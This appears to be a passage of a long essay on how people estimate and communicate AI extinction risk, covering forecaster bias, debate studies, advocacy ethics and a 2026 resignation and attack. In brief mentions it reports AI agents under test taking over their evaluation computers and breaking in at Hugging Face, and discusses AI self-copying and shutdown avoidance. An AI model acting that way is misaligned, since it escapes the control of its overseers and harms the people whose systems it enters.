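The resulting bias may not show up in a person's p(doom). An engineer who puts the risk at 25% can keep working with a clear conscience if she thinks it would be 30% without her company. That belief matters more to her conscience than a low p(doom) does, and it is harder to check. New Humanist describes AI leaders who trust their own future systems to save humanity and expect their rivals' systems to destroy it. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz reports a similar attitude among Anthropic staff, some of whom expect to muddle through because they run things better than "those other idiots". If staff at four companies each think their own company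 is the most careful, at least three of those groups are wrong.

People are also optimistic about their own projects when no money is involved. An alignment researcher who has spent years on a method knows its strengths in detail and hears about many of its flaws from people who irritate her. Ines has the same problem with her treaty. She also wants to keep working on it, and a higher estimate of its chances would make that easier.

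People with low estimates can reply that many of them have no vested interest to protect. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments (mostly on geopolitics), have tended to give much lower estimates of extinction from AI than specialists, and few of them work at AI companies. They do take other risks from AI seriously. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the median expert.

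The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also found no systematic differences between the forecasts of different professions on its expert panel. Such differences might be expected if industry pay were shaping forecasts. But the forecasts were about AI's progress and effects in general. Someone could be accurate about how fast AI will improve and still play down the chance that her employer's product will kill people.

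A person with a motive to make a claim may also have good reasons for it. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, argued in *It's 2030 and we fucked up* in July 2026 that a sudden AI takeover looks less likely than it did a few years ago, and that people should be able to see warning signs first. He granted that current models can be lazy and dishonest, but said they are not adversarial. OpenAI would benefit if people believed this, but they can still check it by studying the models, and knowing who employs Barak won't help them do that.

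### Reasons to guess high

Suppose 10,000 people read the arguments about AI risk. Half conclude that the risk is 2% and half that it is 18%, so their average estimate is 10%. One in ten of the more worried half takes a job in AI safety, as does one in a hundred of the other half. The field then has 500 people who believe 18% and 50 who believe 2%.

(500 × 18% + 50 × 2%) / 550 ≈ 16.5%

The field's average is well above 10%, although nobody reasoned dishonestly and nobody changed their mind after joining.

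Selection probably affects audiences' estimates too. Before Soares's talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was already ten times the AI researchers'. Kestin and Soares think self-selection and differences in the question's wording help explain the gap. Selection may lower estimates inside the companies, because the most alarmed employees are the most likely to resign.

Once someone has joined the field, many of her friends and colleagues will share her worry. She would have less trouble raising her estimate of the risk from 50% to 70% than lowering it to 1%, because if she lowered it she might have to explain to them, and to herself, why she had given up a better-paid career.

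The story is also exciting, and Wennerberg suspects that people who warn of an AI apocalypse enjoy it but can't admit it, since anyone fighting a machine army gets to be heroic whether or not humanity wins. He doesn't judge whether the predictions are true, and the pleasure is no evidence against them. Many worried people would say he has misread them. One alignment researcher, who describes himself as an optimist, wrote that he would be overjoyed for a year if he could somehow lower his estimate to 10%.

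The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2026 that fears about the distant future grow faster than hopes, even when nobody wants to be afraid. He wrote that a good outcome often requires many things to go well, while a bad one may need only one thing to go wrong. People's hopes and fears about tomorrow are about the same size, because disasters are rare, but when they think about the whole world over the next fifty years, they can combine far more technologies, institutions and accidents into frightening stories. They can also base fears on abstract categories that they don't understand well enough to describe a specific disaster. Hanson considers AI close to the most extreme example, because it might affect almost everything and has caused few concrete harms so far.

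His argument explains why someone might feel more frightened after listing forty ways for AI to kill everyone than after listing four, even if the other thirty-six add only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. But his premise can also support the pessimists. If survival requires ten separate things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, humanity has only a 35% chance of surviving, and people are right to be afraid. The optimists need to show that society can survive most of the failures, or notice them in time to recover.

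Readers raised two other objections. The first is that companies are spending more than a trillion dollars on AI because of hopes, so hopes about it can't be very hard to construct. The second is that some of the fears have become concrete. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, and Christiano argues that they followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would, though they lacked the ambition to complete one. The institute's expert panel also readily imagined large benefits when asked. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel expects rapid progress to bring, among other things, a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

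### Putting the two sides together

If one side were just uninformed, a long and careful conversation should help. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group were all specialists, and the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

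Two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

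Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of their disagreement. They also agreed on more than you would expect from their numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

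The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the idea that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader pointed out that the worried group's summary of its view began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' summary of that view left this out. So each side thought the other was relying on a long chain of assumptions.

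One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations would shift their views more than theory would. It would be interesting to ask the same 11 people again after the events of 2026.

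Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would assume people they trust had changed their minds because of surprising new evidence. Both explanations predict that members of a group will change their minds together, so we can't tell from this result which is right.

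Readers of the study also argued about motive. One, a superforecaster himself, thought the worried side had more to lose by changing its mind, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. A superforecaster who raised his estimate to 2% or 3%, he thought, would lose very little. Another reader replied that the researchers had picked these superforecasters because they were sceptical, so their failure to change their minds shows less than it would in a random sample.

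### Do people grow gloomier the longer they study it?

Some alignment researchers say that the people who have thought longest about the problem end up the most pessimistic, and that everyone else should therefore defer to them. They accept that worried people are more likely to enter the field, but argue that if the worry were mistaken, many would drop it after hearing all the arguments for optimism.

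Critics reply that people who study the arguments and reject them usually move on to other work and have little reason to write about the subject. More experienced researchers would then be gloomier on average, even if no individual had become gloomier. Campaigners on climate change or nuclear disarmament could probably point to the same pattern.

The experiment with the two groups counts against the simplest version of the claim. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and hardly changed their estimates, while the worried participants spent 31 hours and became slightly more optimistic. But 80 hours is far less than a career, and the sceptics may have spent that time looking for flaws.

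Oddly, the claim also implies that if Ines knew another year of study would lower her estimate of success from 10% to 5%, she should lower it today. A person who weighs evidence properly can't expect their estimate to move in a particular direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) applies this rule to forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. Forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. We would expect shifts in both directions if people were responding to news, although people following a fashion could produce them too.

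### Track records and job changes

Researchers can at least score forecasts of smaller events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the 38 questions that have since been resolved.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the specialists had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of progress, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. After seeing the result of a typical one of these questions, someone who had trusted both groups equally should favour the specialists by about 2.5 to 1.

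But the specialists did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 320,000 and the real figure was 10,000. Perhaps specialists expect rapid change in whatever they study, which made them look perceptive about AI and naive about carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous a forecaster thought the future was.

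Someone who correctly predicted the speed of progress can still be wrong about the danger, but the expert panel's median estimate of the risk by 2100 was five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. A sceptic whose low estimate depended on slow progress therefore has a good reason to raise it.

Short-term forecasts of disaster are hard to score even when their date arrives, partly because a disaster may leave nobody to score them. If life is still normal in November 2027, someone who had trusted Shlegeris's 20% and a sceptic's 1% equally should favour the sceptic by only about 55 to 45, because a 20% forecast also implies that life will probably go on. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, similarly says that people who warn about 2027 should lose some but not all of their credibility if it passes quietly.

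Researchers could test whether a job biases people's beliefs by comparing their predictions before and after they take it, but nobody seems to have published such a study. A company could ask every applicant to estimate the risk, then two years later ask again both the people it hired and those it nearly hired. If the estimates of those it hired fell from 20% to 12% while the others' stayed at 20%, the job would be the likely cause. Even then, the change might not be bias, because the new staff might have learned something reassuring at the company. Christiano doesn't fit the simple story that company ties lower risk estimates, since he gave his 50% figure two months after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. But he is one person, and he had held some form of his views for years.

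### Moving within the range

An AI system probably can't give Ines a neutral figure. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%, so their agreement makes the question look more settled than it is.

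Ines's estimate of a 10% chance of survival means a 90% risk, far above any figure in the table. If she persuaded herself that the chance was 60%, she would still be more pessimistic than the median AI researcher and the median guest at the summit, and nobody could tell from the number that she had chosen it because it was easier to live with.

She might not be able to tell either. Suppose she forms her estimate by deciding how much to trust three sources, ignoring that they answered different questions. Pessimists like Yudkowsky imply a 5% chance of survival, Christiano 50%, and the median AI researcher 95%. At first she gives them weights of 90%, 9% and 1%. After a hard winter, she changes them to 60%, 25% and 15%.

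0.90 × 5% + 0.09 × 50% + 0.01 × 95% ≈ 10%

0.60 × 5% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 95% ≈ 30%

Her estimate has tripled, though she hasn't misread any facts. She can defend each change to the weights, because Christiano is careful and the researchers know the technology. Kunda thought people need a justification that looks reasonable, and these reasons provide one. A colleague who works best when frightened could adjust the same weights in the other direction.

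Even if informed people can believe anything from 5% to 95%, not every number in that range is reasonable for Ines. She has found some particular arguments convincing, and a hard winter hasn't refuted any of them. A defender of motivational optimism therefore couldn't use the disagreement to justify her picking a cheerful number. Morton and Paul's defence of grit wouldn't justify it either, since it supports only holding an estimate steady.

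She can make the drift easier to catch by choosing her weights before she looks up each source's estimate, and by asking whether she would have accepted the same argument if it had lowered her own estimate. She should also check which of her decisions depend on the difference. If the backup plan is worth paying for at both 10% and 30%, the shift does no harm there. If she would pay for it at 10% but cancel it at 30%, she should ask someone who wants the plan funded to check her weights first.

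## What advocates owe the public

Even after checking her estimate carefully, Ines has to decide how much of it to share with people who will never see how she reached it. Suppose she has twenty minutes to speak at a town hall. She could describe the good future that a treaty would protect, frighten the audience as much as she can, or tell them that she gives humanity a 10% chance. The experiments on messages can't settle which she should do, because she could move people to act and still treat them badly.

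### Encouragement

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, ends *Life 3.0* (2017) with what he calls "mindful optimism," the expectation that good things will happen if people plan carefully and work hard for them. Unconditional optimism, by contrast, is like expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. He compares humanity to a student who comes to him for career advice and can picture only illnesses and accidents in her future. These could happen, but she can't plan a career around them.

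Read literally, mindful optimism doesn't require Ines to believe anything beyond what her evidence supports. She might think there is a one in eight chance that governments will plan carefully and work hard, and that humanity has an 80% chance if they do and none if they don't.

0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10

She is then a mindful optimist with a 10% estimate. But listeners can easily forget the "if", and those who do will believe the figure is 80%.

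In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord borrow Tolkien's word "eucatastrophe" for an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before. They call the chance of such an event existential hope, the opposite of existential risk. If signing a treaty would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 50%, for example, it would be a eucatastrophe, and the chance that it is signed would count toward existential hope. Despite its name, existential hope is therefore a probability, and someone with strictly accurate beliefs may think it is very low. People who use the concept look for good outcomes as well as bad ones, without assuming that they will find both.

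It is harder to tell what viewers of the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* are meant to believe. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, describes a trailer full of warnings, including one from a person who knows AI risk workers who don't expect their children to reach high school. An "apocaloptimist" could be someone who takes both disaster and a wonderful future seriously, which doesn't require believing more than the evidence supports. The word could also describe someone who has heard the warnings and still feels sure that people will cope.

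A September 2026 New York Times editorial, "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again," was more openly hopeful. It compared AI with nuclear weapons and argued that society can restrain a dangerous invention once it decides to. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd (2026) welcomed this as an antidote to fatalism but thought "once it decides to" skipped the hardest part, which is getting people to recognise the danger. Past survival is also weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because people can only look back on apocalypses that humanity avoided.

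### Deliberate alarm

Mudd's doubts come from Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about technology after Hiroshima. Anders thought that people had become able to cause far more destruction than they could imagine. They could know that everyone might die and still not feel it. If he was right, Ines could tell her audience that the risk is 90% and they could react as if she had said 2%. Frightening them might then bring their reactions closer to what the risk warrants.

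Hans Jonas made a similar idea into a rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology could destroy humanity, people should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. He reasoned that evolution can survive its mistakes because it takes small steps, whereas technology takes large ones, and its mistakes may gather too much momentum for anyone to correct. Jonas allowed that a leader might gamble everything to escape destruction, but he thought nobody had the right to stake all of humanity on an improvement it could live without.

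If two equally credible experts put a risk at 2% and 40%, someone who averages them will plan for 21%, while Jonas would want her to plan for close to 40%. She can act on that gloomy assumption and still keep her own estimate, like Pettit's homeowner who budgets for a $110,000 bill.

Jonas's rule is little help when both choices could end in disaster. Amodei has argued that if democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going. A person who fears permanent tyranny as much as extinction could cite Jonas in favour of racing. She and Ines would again have to argue about which disaster is more likely.

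Jonas's rule is about decisions, but he also considered what politicians might have to tell people. He wondered whether they would eventually have to resort to Plato's "noble lie", asking the public to make sacrifices for a hopeful cause when the real reason was fear. He called this a dangerous game. It would combine the worst features of encouragement and alarm, because citizens would be wrong about the odds and about why their leaders wanted their help.

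The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas and Anders in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title means roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying". Dupuy thinks people often have all the information they need about a coming catastrophe but don't believe it. As long as they see it as only one possible future, they behave as though it won't happen. He therefore recommends treating the catastrophe as fated while working to prevent it.

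He illustrates this with a parable by Anders. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, so he goes into the city dressed as a mourner, in sackcloth and ashes. People ask who has died, and he tells them that they have. When they ask when this happened, he says tomorrow. He explains that nobody will be left to mourn after the flood, so he has come to do it early. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build the ark, so that what Noah said may become false.

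### Can a successful warning be true?

If enough of Noah's neighbours had helped the carpenter build the ark, nobody would have drowned and Noah's prediction would have been wrong. Dupuy saw that people who believe the catastrophe is certain have no reason to build an ark, while people who expect the warning to work have no reason to believe that. His solution is to treat the catastrophe as fated except for a small chance that, by accident, it doesn't come. This gives the carpenter a reason to work, but if his work can make a large difference, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe isn't small.

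Warnings given as probabilities can avoid much of this trouble. Suppose the public acts in proportion to the risk it hears about. Let f be the announced risk and r the risk that results:

r(f) = 0.9 − 0.8f

If forecasters announce no risk, nobody acts and the true risk is 90%. If they announce certain doom, everybody acts and the risk falls to 10%. A forecast of 50% produces a risk of 50%, so people can act on that forecast without making it false.

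A campaigner might still prefer to announce 90%. That would lower the true risk to 18% and save about 2.6 billion more people in expectation than the accurate forecast would. The defence of exaggerated alarm is therefore the same as the defence of motivational optimism, except that the campaigner overstates the risk instead of understating it.

This works only while listeners take the campaigner's figure at face value. If they learn that campaigners add 40 points, they will subtract 40 and treat her 90% as 50%. The exaggeration can do its worst damage later, when the next speaker honestly says 50%, listeners treat it as 10%, and the risk rises to 82%.

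Sometimes any single risk figure an advocate gives will be wrong, because hearing it changes what people do. If people act only when they hear a risk above 60%, a figure of 60% or less leaves the risk at 90%, while a higher figure prompts them to act and lowers the risk to 10%. An advocate can avoid the problem by stating both possibilities: "If we do nothing, I think the risk is 90%. If we all act, it's 10%." That remains true whatever the audience does. Doctors warn smokers this way, and a patient who quits and lives doesn't prove the warning wrong.

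### Saying what you believe

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy describes the institute's approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it". MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the most advanced AI development worldwide. It thinks politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their children.

Several people had advised MIRI to sound more moderate and not to waste its credibility on being weird. MIRI replied that plenty of organisations already sounded moderate, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a diluted message would never persuade anyone to take drastic measures.

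These are mostly claims about what works, and they could be wrong. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, describes a rival group, the incrementalists, who think a cautious manner keeps academics, companies and governments willing to talk to them. If bluntness turned out to persuade fewer politicians, an organisation that valued it only as a tactic would drop it. MIRI seems to value accuracy for other reasons too. It wants technical audiences to hold it to a high standard, and *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by one of its writers, says that respectability may be overrated but credibility isn't. The writer says the team's caution best explains why it had published so little in six months.

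Soares, by then MIRI's president, made the case to other advocates in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He described a dinner where he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

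Soares also described a disagreement over SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares's who had helped write the bill thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already too mild. Politicians had taken it for an attempt to protect big companies from competition, which he found understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He admitted the bill's failure fitted both views equally well.

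Soares's better evidence came from sending a forthcoming book to possible endorsers. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He was open about how selective this evidence was, since few of the celebrities he emailed replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. His friend was surprised by the praise, but pointed out that the fact that courage worked in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. Praising a book is also much easier than voting for a treaty, and at the time, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised this one would do so publicly.

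The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is compatible with the 66% to 98% estimates that five MIRI researchers had given a few years earlier, although it sounds more certain. The title is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and a person can be nearly sure of that while thinking there is a fair chance that nobody will build it.

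In the last chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humanity won the Second World War and has so far avoided nuclear war, and they suggest things for politicians, journalists and voters to do. Elected officials had told them that they saw the danger but were afraid to mention it, so the book asks readers to imagine how silly it would be if most decision-makers were worried and each thought they were alone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Perhaps; perhaps not" to the question of whether humanity can survive if only some people do their part. They end the book with a prayer that its predictions will prove wrong and a plea to humanity to rise to the occasion and win.

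The chapter offers encouragement by describing what could work, without giving odds that it will. Even so, reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, wrote that they did not fully share the chapter's apparent optimism about delaying superintelligence everywhere until it is safe, although Yudkowsky is rarely criticized as too optimistic.

Even when advocates are candid, listeners may not draw the intended conclusion. Some people who hear that a technology could overpower humanity will decide that they should build it first. According to the book itself, MIRI introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first major funder at a conference. Altman once credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

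### A resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Fortune, 2026). He gave no probability, and he was describing his colleagues' beliefs, which he was in a good position to know.

He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Sceptics have suspected AI companies of playing up the danger to make their products seem powerful, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by raising its valuation. (The equity he has pledged to donate presumably came from OpenAI.)

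The rest of his thread was more hopeful than the part that became famous. As translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He was optimistic about coordination because he thought incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, another AI company, that July had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He wrote that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

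Fortune's report on the resignation quoted the warnings and left out the optimism about coordination. In a commentary for the same magazine, a reporter complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon had included some suggestions, but most were for people in the industry. An ordinary reader of the full thread would have learned that agreements were possible, but not how to help bring one about.

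Evan Hubinger's reply was at least as frank. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The writer Cal Newport's response was headed *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The public would be worse off if Hubinger had stayed in his job and said nothing, although a warning does sound like a threat when it comes from someone who is still helping to build the technology.

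Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that journalists had treated the two men as authorities simply because they worked in the industry. The complaint is fair, because a sincere belief can still be false. Ball also argued that the industry had imposed the whole extinction story on everyone else. This is hard to accept, because he himself traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

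Coxon's sharpest objection was that a private company should not start such a gamble from its own internal chat. People can't accept or refuse a risk that nobody has told them about, so employees of the companies have a strong duty to be candid. Ines isn't exposing anyone to danger, but she asks people for their evenings, their savings and sometimes their careers. They are entitled to decide with the same information she has, and if she distorts the odds in either direction, she makes part of that decision for them.

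Advocates can still use emotion and theatre. Noah's performance would pass Salamon's transparency test, because he tells the crowd why he is in mourning and the carpenter comes anyway. A campaigner who secretly adds 40 points would fail the test, as would the politicians in Jonas's noble lie.

### What true statements leave out

Advocates can mislead people without saying anything false, by leaving facts out. Suppose a listener thinks humanity has a 10% chance of survival, or odds of 1 to 9. An advocate knows three facts that should each double those odds and three that should each halve them. If she mentions only the first three, the odds become 8 to 9, and the listener's estimate rises to 47%. If she mentions only the other three, it falls to 1.4%. If she mentioned all six, it would stay at 10%.

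An AI safety researcher published an essay listing concrete reasons for hope about AI. A reader who said he liked accurate beliefs asked him to also list the truths he had left out because they didn't further hope. The researcher replied that he hadn't left out truths for that reason and hadn't meant to imply that the situation was good. He found a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible, and called that awful. He described hope as an attitude toward the facts rather than a claim about them.

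He found a 10% chance of doom less credible than a 90% chance. He thought researchers were unlikely to understand the inside of AI models well enough by the time they needed to, and put their chance of doing so between 0 and 40%. He also said that there might be little time left and that civilisation was not handling the problem well.

The researcher was consistent, because his essay had argued only against being highly confident that doom is nearly certain. A person can reject that confidence and still be very worried. But someone who read only the essay could easily have come away much more cheerful than he was. He said that explaining his views in full, in a way the public wouldn't misunderstand, would be a large and difficult project, and that he would probably spend the time on other work.

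Few advocates have time for that project, and it wouldn't fit in a twenty-minute talk. MIRI expected to leave nuance and complexity out of its popular book, so it planned a detailed online reference to cover them, but a reference helps only the readers who look it up. A speaker can at least tell the audience what kind of list they are getting. If Ines says that she will give her reasons for hope and that her overall estimate is 10%, her audience is unlikely to mistake the reasons for the estimate. It would also help her to ask herself the reader's question before she speaks, whether the talk is hopeful or frightening.

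### When the date passes

According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of the following year. Many people will remember this as a prediction about December 2027, even though he said "could".

The more an advocate exaggerates a risk, the more trust she loses if the predicted event doesn't happen. A calm year is only weak evidence against an honest forecast of 20%, such as Shlegeris's. But suppose an advocate believes the chance is 20% and announces 90% to get attention, while a sceptic says 1%. After a calm year, a listener who had trusted the advocate and the sceptic equally should give the advocate only about 9% of his trust. She will then find it hard to warn him about the following year, when the danger may be greater.

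Promises of success carry a similar risk. A volunteer who gave up a good salary because Ines told him "We're going to win this" will feel cheated if the treaty talks collapse, and he may not believe what she says about the next round.

Jonas thought it would be very unjust to mock people for raising an alarm if the disaster never came, since they raised it to prevent the disaster. Programmers, for example, spent years fixing the year 2000 bug, which would have made software misread the date. When few serious failures followed, many people concluded that there had been no real danger.

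Anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. The Y2K programmers could show which software they had repaired and what it would have done otherwise. If no AI disaster has happened by the end of December 2027, AI advocates should have to point to comparable evidence. A six-week delay in one company's training run would explain very little. If they can't find a better explanation, some of them should lower their estimates of the risk.

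### Does apocalyptic language encourage violence?

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about AI causing human extinction (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet decided what he did or why.

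People quickly began to argue about who else was to blame for the attack. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look hard at what they had helped incite, and called the attack the logical outcome of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", while granting that technology isn't always good for everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which quoted Altman, also quoted the view that the AI safety community was not to blame but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

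Others pointed out that the industry had used the same language for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted that in 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, seemed to accept part of the criticism when he asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'*).

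Abrams makes the fullest argument that apocalyptic language is dangerous. She thinks people who expect the world to end will tolerate more risk and support more extreme acts. Her examples include the Islamic State and Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs for nearly twenty years because he thought technology was ruining humanity. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times.

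That poll partly undermines her case. Forty per cent of American adults is roughly 100 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone, so believing in the apocalypse can't be enough to make a person violent. But a rare effect can still matter when a message reaches a huge audience. If one person in 50 million reacts to a frightening post with violence, a post that reaches 100 million people will produce two attackers. Nobody knows the true rate, and some people who turn violent would have done so over another cause.

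Abrams thinks AI leaders must be open about the risks but should avoid "doomerism", and that discussion should rest on facts, not fear. This is reasonable advice for an executive who exaggerates, but it is less useful to someone who has looked at the facts and concluded that everyone may die.

Such a person would also be wrong to keep quiet. Suppose a carpenter on Clifford's emigrant ship finds that the hull is rotten. If the carpenter tells the passengers, one of them might attack the owner, but if he stays silent for that reason, they will all sail without knowing. Most people would think he should speak, but carefully. He can tell them that the hull is rotten and that the harbour master can stop the ship. He doesn't need to call the owner a murderer, and he should say plainly that nobody may hurt the owner.

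Many advocates said this after the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the act utterly indefensible. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Soares argued that when people kill for a cause, leaders who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. Another writer quoted in the newsletter objected that thinking violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it.

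Mowshowitz answered in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that people stress the practical argument, that violence would not work, because it is less obvious, and that almost everyone already agrees violence is immoral. He also thought a few worried people needed to change how they talk. Advocates should probably make both arguments. Someone convinced that the stakes override ordinary morality may listen only to the practical one, but people who never hear the moral argument could conclude that violence would be fine if it worked.

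The man accused of the attack had joined PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. If he carried out the attack, the warning didn't prevent it, but PauseAI argues that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act with others. If that is right, Ines should end her talk by telling the audience when the next meeting is.
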